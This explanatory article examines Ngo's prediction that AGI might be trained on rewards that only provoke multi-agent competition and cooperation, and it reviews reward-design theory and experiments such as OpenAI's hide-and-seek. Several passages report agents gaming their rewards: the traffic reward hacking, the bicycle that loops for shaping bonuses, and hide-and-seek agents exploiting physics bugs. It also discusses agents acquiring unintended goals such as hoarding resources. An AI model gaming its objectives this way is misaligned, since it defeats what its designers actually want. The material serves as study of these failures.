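# Training agents on rewards that matter only because they provoke competition and cooperation

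## What it means to reward something that does not matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Designers usually reward the outcome they want, so a chess program might get a point for winning. They can also reward something nobody needs, such as collecting virtual food in a simulated world, in the hope that agents competing and cooperating for it will learn abilities that nobody knows how to reward directly. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, predicted in 2020 that developers might train artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability) in this way. He also argued that the particular reward its designers chose would have little influence on such a system's goals.

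### Agents, rewards and training

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. A robot picking apples in a simulated orchard is an agent; the trees, the apples and any other robots make up its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to what it does ("walk towards the nearest apple" would be a simple one). The *reward function* is the rule that turns what happens into a number, say 1 for each apple picked and 0 for everything else. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the subject, writes the agent's task as the choice of a policy $\pi$ that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

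$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $T$ is the last step. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in the environment and in the agent's choices.

Training is the search for such a policy. In one common family of algorithms, the agent acts for a while, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions more likely if they were followed by more reward than expected at that point. The adjustment doesn't depend on why an action led to more reward. If an apple-picker bumps a rival off the path, reaches the tree first and scores its 1, it becomes more likely to bump rivals in the future, even though the reward function has no term for bumping. The rewards Ngo had in mind work through side effects like this one.

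### Learning against and alongside others

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that when several agents learn in one environment, each maximising its own reward, the environment looks unstable to each agent because the others keep changing what they do. *Self-play* is training in which an agent's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself, as when a Go program plays against last week's version. A game is *zero-sum* if the players' payoffs always add up to zero; in chess, one side's win is the other side's loss. In zero-sum self-play, the average reward carries no information about skill, because two beginners share the wins between them just as two grandmasters do.

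*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) introduced the term *autocurriculum* for a sequence of challenges that arises because learners keep adapting to one another. It begins with a solitaire game in which the player places black stones on a 19×19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If an opponent places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia, and the extra difficulty comes entirely from the opponent. The paper presents autocurricula as a way round the "problem problem", its name for the labour of building enough new environments by hand to keep agents learning.

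Self-play is not guaranteed to keep producing new challenges. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, meeting the same challenges again. Forgetting can cause a similar problem in more complex games. If a program forgets how to beat its earlier versions, their strategies can become effective again. Successful self-play programs therefore generally train against a wide range of older versions as well as the latest.

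Cooperation can also produce new challenges, chiefly through *social dilemmas*. In a social dilemma, each agent may do better by defecting (acting selfishly), but, as *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) puts it, all agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two prisoners each decide whether to lie or confess. If both lie, each serves 2 years, and if both confess, each serves 7. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does (1 year against 2, or 7 against 8), but both serve less time if both lie than if both confess.

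Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, state the general condition with four payoffs. Write $R$ for the payoff of mutual cooperation (a different $R$ from the reward function above), $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. A game with two players and two choices is a social dilemma when

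$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and when at least one of two temptations is present: greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$). Counting years in jail as negative payoffs gives $R = -2$, $P = -7$, $T = -1$ and $S = -8$, so the prisoners have both motives to defect.

Such dilemmas produce autocurricula because solving one tends to create another. Herders who share a pasture each gain by adding animals, even when the land can't support more. They can agree to punish those who overgraze, but punishing takes effort, and each herder would rather someone else did it. Leibo and colleagues (2019) suggest that these dilemmas can keep growing in scope and complexity, since every arrangement for enforcing cooperation also needs people to maintain it.

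### Three things called a proxy

The word *proxy* causes some trouble here, because people can apply it to three quite different things.

A proxy is usually a measurable stand-in for an outcome that the designers value. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. A designer might reward average vehicle speed as a proxy for good traffic flow. This is reasonable under ordinary human driving, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained cars on speed alone, the correlation broke down, and the true reward was lower than under the ordinary driving they started from. They call this reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) applies a stricter test: a proxy is "hackable" if some change of policy could raise the proxy score while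 lowering the true reward. Few proxies that anyone would use are likely to be unhackable by this definition.

A proxy can also be a hint that speeds up learning. An agent rewarded only for winning at football may play for a very long time before it gets any useful feedback, so its designers might add a small reward for touching the ball to help it learn to win. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. Murphy warns that the agent might instead learn to touch the ball and let it go, over and over, and never try to win.

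The proxy in Ngo's prediction is a reward that designers choose only because it makes agents compete or cooperate. The rewarded outcome does not matter to them. Designers who reward agents for gathering virtual food, for example, are not trying to get more real food, and the gathering is not a step towards some final task in the simulation. They would be satisfied if the agents became highly intelligent but gathered little food. Whether a reward is a proxy in this sense therefore depends on the *designer's objective*, meaning what the designer wants from training. A point for winning at Go rewards the aim itself if the designer wants a strong Go program, but it is a proxy if the designer wants general reasoning skill and has no interest in Go.

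Ngo describes such rewards as lacking intrinsic importance, by which he means importance to the designers. The word has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, where *intrinsic reward* or *intrinsic motivation* refers to methods that encourage an agent to explore without any external signal. Murphy describes one such method, a curiosity bonus that is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a given situation. Virtual food would be an extrinsic reward in this sense because it comes from the environment, but it still has no intrinsic value to anybody.

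### Ngo's prediction

Ngo set out the idea in *Multi-agent safety*, a short post of May 2020. He starts from the premise that building AGI by machine learning requires a curriculum, a sequence of tasks or environments that develops general cognitive skills. He suspects that designing one would be very difficult, because the programs of 2020 did very well at Go, StarCraft and language modelling without seeming to have very general skills. Self-play generates a curriculum automatically for zero-sum games, because the opponent is always about the right strength. Autocurricula extend this to many agents in large simulated worlds, and Ngo takes human evolution as a good reason to treat that route to AGI seriously.

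In his example, agents earn reward by gathering virtual food, which puts them in competition with each other. To gather more, they might develop theories of their simulated physics, invent new ways to communicate, or form coalitions. The designers should care far more about these skills than about the food.

Ngo says that the skills would be much harder to recognise and reward directly, but doesn't explain why. The simulator already tracks food, so counting it takes one line of code. An agent's theory of physics, if it has one, is somewhere in the weights of a neural network, and an observer sees only that the agent throws stones accurately. Nobody can specify a new communication technique in advance. A coalition exists only in how several agents behave over time, and two agents that happen to walk towards the same food can look like one. A designer could write a rough test for each skill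 and reward agents for passing it, but training would then raise scores on the test without necessarily improving the skill, which is the same problem as with average vehicle speed.

Ngo therefore predicts that researchers will settle for rewards without "much intrinsic importance", chosen because agents that pursue them have to compete and cooperate in sophisticated ways. The agents' most interesting and intelligent behaviour will then be behaviour that the reward function does not directly encourage, since much of the pressure on them will come from interacting with one another. The post is mainly about groups, but he thinks that many of its arguments also apply to a single agent in a complex environment, where difficulties in the environment could create the pressure that rivals create in a group.

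He put all this forward tentatively. He thought the scenario "fairly plausible", and in the introduction to *Shaping safer goals*, the series that includes the post, he calls every remedy he proposes "speculative brainstorming" and says he is not confident in any of them as a research direction. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (January 2021), he repeats that agents trained together might learn many skills for competing or cooperating that have little to do with the task itself. One of the eight claims is that multi-agent training is among the most likely ways to build AGI, but he warns that he does not believe all eight as stated.

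### The skills claim and the goals claim

Ngo's picture contains two claims that need separate evidence.

The *skills claim* is that rewards the designers do not care about produce general abilities when they make agents compete or cooperate. Establishing this requires *transfer*, meaning improvement on tasks that were not part of training. For example, an agent that has learned to form coalitions over virtual food would also have to negotiate better about something else. Clever behaviour that nobody rewarded is not enough, because it might be useless outside the world where the agents learned it.

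The *goals claim* is that the reward does not determine which goals the agents end up with. It relies on a distinction in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, September 2020) between what selection or design fits an agent to do well and what the agent itself wants to achieve. Insects, for example, maintain complex societies by instinct, without understanding what they are contributing to. In the food-gathering world, the designers reward agents for gathering food in the hope that they learn to reason, but the agents may come to want something else, such as to acquire resources of every kind or to outdo their neighbours. Murphy reports a well-known "reward hypothesis" that maximising an expected sum of rewards captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Even if that is right, it concerns which goals a reward can express, not which goals an agent acquires when trained on that reward.

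Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* also moves rather quickly from behaviour to goals. It supposes that most of the agents' behaviour would not be very sensitive to the specific reward function, and asks how designers could then affect the agents' goals. But agents might build coalitions in much the same way whether they were rewarded for food or for territory, and still want food in the first case and territory in the second. An experiment that found the same behaviour under two different rewards would not by itself show what the agents wanted.

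Either claim could be true without the other. Agents trained in a long simulated rivalry might become excellent general reasoners that care only about food, in which case the reward would have fixed their goal after all. Or they might develop a desire to hoard that nobody chose, but learn nothing that works outside the simulation.

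## The theory of designing a reward that differs from the aim

A designer who wants agents to learn general reasoning but rewards them for getting virtual food is using a reward that differs from the aim. Reinforcement learning researchers were studying this mismatch years before Ngo's prediction, partly because some agents do better at what the designer wants when they are rewarded for something else. This research explains when that happens, and it rules out one well-known family of rewards as a way to create competition or cooperation.

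A small food-gathering game illustrates the results. Two agents share a berry patch. At harvest, each can cooperate by leaving enough berries for the bushes to recover, or defect by taking every berry it can reach. The table shows how much food each agent gets, with "you" first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

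This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with food in place of years in jail. If each agent is rewarded for its own food, defecting gets it 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore *dominant*, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of a reward into a search problem. Their model was evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but gives them hunger, thirst and curiosity to act on. Take an agent $A$, including its learning algorithm, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that it could learn from, and a range of environments $E$. Training the agent on reward $r$ in environment $E$ produces a history $h$, the record of everything that happens in the agent's lifetime. The designer then scores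 that history with a function $F$, which the paper calls fitness. The optimal reward is the one whose agents score best on average:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h_{A,r,E})\big]$$

The agent learns only from $r$, and the designer judges only by $F$. Nothing in the formula requires the two to look alike.

A reward that differs from the aim can help an agent score higher on $F$ because real agents have limits. An agent that could maximise $F$ directly would by definition get the highest score. Suppose that one agent has the berry patch to itself, and that holding back yields 3 at every harvest while stripping the bushes yields 5 once and nothing afterwards. An agent that plans only one harvest ahead compares 3 with 5 and strips the bushes. If the designer adds a bonus of 2.5 for leaving the bushes intact, the same agent compares 5.5 with 5 and holds back, so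 over ten harvests it collects 30 instead of 5. An agent that could plan two harvests ahead would not need the bonus.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea on simulated birds that hunt worms in a small grid of dead-end corridors. The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten. In one experiment, a bird sometimes had to plan eight steps ahead to find a route to the worm, but the researchers limited it to fewer. They added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current position, which made it explore systematically when it could see no worm within its planning range. At some depths, a bird rewarded for the best mixture of worms and novelty did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further and was rewarded only for worms. When birds could plan the full eight steps, the bonus gave no advantage.

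Memory made a bigger difference. In a second experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it and could not remember where it had looked. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate fewer than one per 100,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate about 600. The best reward in the search gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, and birds trained on it ate about 7,450. A bird that could remember where it had looked ate about 11,500, so rewarding novelty made up for much of the missing memory.

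Limited learning time can have the same effect. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent scored a point for every step on which it was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. Drinking scored nothing. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. But if avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the agent drank so much that it seldom ate. In principle, the agent could have learned from food alone that drinking was worthwhile, but its lifetime was only 75,000 steps.

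Another of their experiments comes closer to Ngo's idea. Agents lived in a world with two closed boxes, which were empty for the first 10,000 steps and contained food after that. The best of 54,000 rewards encouraged agents to open boxes from the start, when doing so had no value, and those agents could get the food as soon as it appeared. Agents trained on the best food-based reward had to start learning to open boxes at that point. Rewarding an activity that was useless at the time did build a useful skill, but the skill was narrow, and the researchers had chosen the reward by checking how much it helped later.

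The theory supports Ngo less than these results suggest. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate reward, so the benefit should shrink as agents become more capable. Ngo's designers have another reason to use a separate reward, because they cannot write "general reasoning" as a reward. The same difficulty makes it harder to search for a good reward, since the search needs a number for $F$. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows the designer to observe more than the agent does, which suggests a partial solution. Designers could set finished agents an exam that plays no part in training, since grading a few agents afterwards is easier than grading every step they take. But a designer who tries thousands of rewards and keeps the one with the best exam results is selecting for the exam, and may get agents that are good at little else.

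The search also takes a lot of computation, since each candidate reward requires training another agent. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that the original exhaustive search does not scale. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead adjusts the reward while the agent learns, using experience from that agent's own lifetime. This avoids much of the trial and error, but someone still has to define success.

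### Hints that leave the best behaviour alone

The bonuses above deliberately change what the agent does. Reward shaping, like the bonus for touching a football, is meant only to speed up learning, but it can go badly wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle that earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move. The designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 each time, without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998. They rewarded their simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

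The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which works rather like height on a hill. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This $F$ is a bonus, unlike the designer's score in the previous formula. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the bicycle example $\gamma$ is 1, and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward adds a bonus of 3 and a step back now subtracts 3, so going back and forth gives a total reward of $-2$, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

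The same cancellation happens along any route. Adding up the bonuses over an agent's whole life gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (This holds if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task has an end, the final state needs a potential of zero.) All that remains is the potential of the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

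Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than adding a potential-based bonus or rescaling the reward may make a worse policy look best. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that instead starts with the potentials in its initial estimates.

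With several agents there is usually no single best policy, so it is natural to preserve the *Nash equilibria* instead. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by switching alone. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the argument by holding all the other agents' policies fixed. The remaining agent's total reward then changes by the same constant whatever it does, so its best reply stays the same, and so do the equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proved the converse, that a bonus of any other form may alter the equilibria of some game.

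If the start of a single harvest in the berry patch has a potential of 2 and the end has a potential of 0, shaping changes an agent's four possible payoffs from 3, 0, 5 and 1 to 1, −2, 3 and −1. Defecting still beats cooperating by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector, as it would for any other choice of potentials. The guarantee that makes shaping safe also prevents it from changing which action is dominant, so a designer who wants the agents to cooperate at this harvest has to use a reward that is not potential-based.

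When a game has several equilibria, however, potential-based shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where two agents could take a safe reward of 9 or try to match each other's actions, for 10 if they matched and −10 if they did not. Without shaping, the agents reached the better, matching outcome about 72% of the time. A helpful potential raised this to 100%. A misleading one reduced it to 0%, but the agents then settled on the safe option, which was also an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when the researchers rewarded mismatching with a bonus that was not potential-based. Devlin and Kudenko also cite earlier work on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which one shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a better joint outcome. Potential-based shaping can therefore help agents find cooperation that the game already supports, but it cannot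 make cooperation worthwhile in a game where it otherwise isn't.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee.

### Linking one agent's reward to another's

Suppose instead that the designer rewards each agent in the berry patch with a mixture of both harvests:

$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\times\text{own food} + w\times\text{other's food}$$

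At $w = 0$, each agent's reward is its own food, and at $w = 0.5$, both agents get the same reward, half the total food. Changing $w$ does not change the rules of the patch.

If the other agent defects, an agent that cooperates gets no food and the other gets 5, so the cooperator's reward is $5w$. If both defect, each gets 1 food and a reward of 1 for any $w$. Cooperating is therefore better when $w > 0.2$.

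If the other agent cooperates, cooperating gives both agents 3, for a reward of 3. Defecting gives the agent 5 and the other 0, for a reward of $5(1-w)$. Cooperating is better when $3 > 5(1-w)$, or $w > 0.4$.

Below 0.2, defection is dominant, and above 0.4, cooperation is. Between the two values, an agent does best by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator. If each agent settles on a definite choice, then in any stable outcome one collects 5 and the other nothing. The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If stripping a cooperator's share yielded 4 instead of 5, for example, both thresholds would be 0.25 and the middle range would disappear.

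The designer can also push the agents the other way, by rewarding each with its own food minus the other's. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 5 and cooperating earns 0. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −5. Defection was already dominant when agents cared only about their own food, but its advantage has grown from 2 or 1, depending on the opponent, to 5 against either. The game is also now zero-sum. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 0, so the agents no longer have a shared reason to avoid ruining the patch.

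The agents gathered only food in all these versions. Replacing berries with pebbles, or multiplying every payoff by ten, would not change the results, because the behaviour depends on how one agent's reward relates to the other's. A designer can build that relation into the reward, as here, and researchers have trained agents on mixtures of this sort. In Ngo's scenario, the relation comes from the environment instead, where agents compete for the same scarce food.

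Getting agents to cooperate is also a different aim from getting them to learn. Above 0.4, an agent in this game can cooperate every time without knowing anything about its partner. Between 0.2 and 0.4, its best choice depends on what its partner is about to do, so it benefits from being able to predict that. In richer worlds, even fully cooperative agents would have plenty to work out, such as who should search where. But a designer who wants agents to learn social reasoning would not necessarily choose the reward that produces the most cooperation.

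### Why evenly matched opponents teach most

The strength of the opponent matters as well as the reward. Suppose a game pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and an agent wins with probability $p$. The variance of the result, the average squared distance from its expected value, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

At even odds this is 0.25, its highest value. For an agent that wins 99% of its games, it is about 0.01.

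Learning algorithms of the kind described earlier strengthen actions that lead to more reward than expected. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, an agent that expects to win 99% of its games gets only 0.01 more than expected when it wins. A loss is much more informative, at 0.99 less than expected, but happens only once in a hundred games. The agent could play for a long time before finding out which of two openings is better. An agent that loses 99% of its games has the same problem, because its wins are just as rare. At even odds, every result is half a point above or below what the agent expected, so the algorithm can learn a substantial amount from every game.

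The variance of a game's result comes partly from the agent's own choices and partly from luck and the other player. The agent can learn only from the part that comes from its own choices. A coin toss has a variance of 0.25, but a player learns nothing from it because their choices don't affect the result. The total variance, $p(1-p)$, is the upper limit on the part the agent can learn from, and this limit is highest when the players are evenly matched.

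Self-play keeps opponents close to this point automatically. A designer could try to do the same by hand, adapting the reward to the learner's progress. One construction in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) penalises the worst available action first and, once the learner has stopped using it, adds a penalty for the second worst. This requires the designer to know which actions are bad. An improving rival will punish bad actions even if the designer can't identify them, although two evenly matched players may also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

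### The claim that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the most ambitious claim for simple rewards in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that all the abilities we count as intelligence serve a single end, collecting as much reward as possible. Most approaches to AI had given each ability its own problem, such as recognising objects for perception. Silver and colleagues argue that an agent maximising one reward in a rich enough environment would need perception, knowledge, language and social intelligence to do it, so a powerful reinforcement learner could be a route to AGI. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts one of their examples, a squirrel hiding nuts. The squirrel only has to keep hunger down, but doing so takes motor control, memory, perception and some understanding of other squirrels.

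This is close to Ngo's prediction. The squirrel, like his virtual food-gatherers, has a simple reward, and its abilities come mostly from the difficulty of its world. McGill University slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better slogan. That fits the berry patch, where a reward of food led to quite different behaviour depending on which other agents' food counted towards it.

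*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known reply. Vamplew and colleagues reject both the claim that a single number is enough and the claim that methods with several separate objectives are only for special cases. Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a single number can represent a weighted combination of goals, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. The berry patch shows what a weighted combination loses. At $w = 0.4$, an agent earns a reward of 3 whether it takes 5 and leaves the other agent with nothing or shares the patch for 3 each. If it receives only that total, it has no reason to prefer either outcome. If it receives the two harvests as separate numbers, it can still tell the outcomes apart, and a designer could later change how much each harvest counts.

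Other critics objected to more than the use of a single number as the reward. Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that maximising reward alone cannot account for knowledge, learning, language or social intelligence. *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), an article on the technology site TechTalks, calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that Silver and colleagues repeatedly assert it without specific evidence. The complaint has some force, because if an agent in a simulated world fails to become intelligent, a defender can always reply that the world was not rich enough.

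Later work has not settled the dispute. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* makes the narrower question more precise by defining what it would mean for a single reward signal to rank policies as the designer does. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) calls the view of Silver and colleagues influential but notes that a reward function may be unable to express every ordering of policies a designer might want. *On the universal definition of intelligence* agrees with Vamplew and colleagues but concedes that rewards made of several numbers are difficult to design and bring other problems.

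The argument over single numbers matters less for rewards of Ngo's kind, because his designers don't need the reward to express everything they want. They only need a number that puts agents under the right kind of pressure to compete and cooperate, and a reward for food would do. The objection that evidence is missing is more serious, because neither the hypothesis nor the theory of reward design establishes how rich the world must be or whether skills learned there will work elsewhere.

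## Simulated worlds in which competition taught unrewarded skills

When Ngo made his prediction in 2020, researchers had already trained agents on simple contests in simulated worlds. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and are still among the clearest examples of agents learning skills that were not directly rewarded. More recently, researchers have used similar methods to train real racing drones.

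### Learning from wins and losses

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, pitted simulated bodies against each other in four games. Some bodies had four legs and others had a human shape. In the sumo game, each wrestler tried to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. In another game, a runner tried to get past a blocker. The other two were a race to opposite ends of the arena and a penalty shootout. The reward was generally 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. A draw in sumo gave both wrestlers −1,000, so they couldn't gain by stalling.

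A body that moves its joints at random will almost never win most of these games, which leaves a learning algorithm with no wins to reinforce. Bansal and colleagues therefore paid the agents at every step for basic movement, such as standing up or approaching the goal, and gradually withdrew the payment. The reward at step $t$ was

$$r_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the movement reward and $R$ is the result of the game. The term $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last step, $T$, and 0 before that. The weight $\alpha$ falls steadily to 0, typically over the first 10–15% of training, and after that only the result counts. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, an agent gets half the movement reward at each step and 500 for a win.

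The agents went on to learn a good deal that neither reward mentioned. Blockers raised their hands to stop runners, and runners learned to duck. One sumo wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers darted left and right before shooting, apparently to fool the goalkeeper. (The shootout reward was less pure than the others. The researchers gave a successful goalkeeper an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for finishing on its feet, because this made the defending look more realistic.)

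To test whether the movement reward was responsible for these skills, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that received it in full throughout, on top of the reward for the result. These agents lost clearly to the ones whose movement reward had faded. The wrestlers just stood up and moved to the centre of the ring. Goalkeepers stayed on their feet without learning to defend, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. The sizes of the rewards help explain this. A humanoid wrestler received 5 for every step on which it stayed upright, so standing for 200 steps brought as much reward as a win. Winning also ended the match, and with it the reward for standing.

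DeepMind faced the same problem of rare rewards in a team game and solved it differently. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens and the game's points. Two teams of two tried to carry each other's flag home, and players could tag opponents to send them back to their base. A game lasted five minutes, or 4,500 actions per player. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, because one result gives very little information about which of several thousand actions helped.

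The researchers solved this by letting the reward itself evolve. The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as capturing a flag, and each agent had its own table $w$ giving a value to each kind. Training then worked on two levels:

$$\text{inner: } \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, w(\rho_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{outer: } \max_{w}\; \Pr(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

At the inner level, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted an agent's policy $\pi$ to maximize its reward from the events $\rho_t$, as valued by its current table. At the outer level, an evolutionary process adjusted the tables. Thirty agents trained together, playing with and against each other. From time to time the process compared two agents, and if one was sufficiently weaker, it received a copy of the other's policy and table. The process then occasionally raised or lowered an inherited value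 by 20%. An agent whose table led it to chase useless events would lose games, and the process would eventually overwrite its table.

This is the search that Singh and colleagues described, with winning as the designer's score, except that the rewards changed during training, so trying a new set of rewards didn't require a new agent. Early on, the evolved reward for picking up the opponents' flag was high. Later it fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled. Midway through training, the agents often followed their teammates, but later they mostly stopped and defended their own base more.

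Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents against 40 people with experience of first-person games. On maps that neither side had seen before, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. The agents reacted faster to a newly visible opponent, in about 258 milliseconds against 559 for humans, and tagged more accurately, hitting with 80% of their tags against 48%. But when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than the humans.

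### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is closer to Ngo's picture, since OpenAI had no use for agents that hide well. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes games between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a physics simulator with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could drag the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At each step, every hider received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any hider and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. An agent that went too far outside the play area received a penalty of 10. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and no agent received any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The reward function included no terms for the boxes or ramps.

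At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together and lock them to make forts. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. Within another 10 million, the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

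Some of the tricks agents learned would be useless outside the simulator. An agent could ride a box because the simulator let it push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, so if it gripped the box underneath it, the box moved too. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders leave the play area behind a shield of boxes, and agents exploit small errors in the simulated physics.

The strategies also depended on the variety of the world. With random walls and random starting positions, all six stages appeared, even when each team had only one member. When the researchers removed the walls and fixed the starting positions and the shapes of the boxes, the agents stopped after two stages. The amount of experience in each training update also mattered. In two runs with much smaller batches, the agents never learned to defend against ramps. These results give some support to the idea that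 a simple reward needs a rich world, but they also mean that competition alone was not enough to keep producing new challenges.

Baker and colleagues tested whether a curiosity bonus could teach the same skills without opponents. They trained other agents in the same kind of world and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. When only the boxes' positions on the floor counted, a single agent moved the boxes a lot. When the boxes' rotation and speed also counted, it moved them much less, probably because there were so many possible situations that almost all of them were new. A more advanced form of curiosity did only slightly better when the researchers gave it everything the agents could observe. Curiosity therefore worked well only if somebody decided in advance that box positions were interesting, whereas in hide-and-seek the opponents gave agents a reason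 to move boxes. The amount of movement is only a rough measure of skill, though, because an agent can push boxes around without building anything.

### Racing drones

The most recent of these experiments is a collaboration between the University of Zurich's Robotics and Perception Group and Google DeepMind. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small drones in simulation to race each other through seven gates, then flew real drones with the same policies at up to 22 metres per second.

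Most of the reward was for getting closer to the next gate. A drone also received a small bonus for its position in the race, at most 0.01 per step. At 50 steps a second, the leader earns about 0.5 a second for its rank, compared with about 15 a second for progress if it flies a 75-metre lap in five seconds. Drones lost reward for rotating fast and for flying within 20 centimetres of another drone, and collisions carried a further penalty. The designers therefore rewarded much of what they wanted, which makes this a weaker test of Ngo's prediction than hide-and-seek. Geles and colleagues suggest that the drones learned safe conduct "without explicit safety constraints", which is true only if penalties for closeness and crashing do not count as safety constraints.

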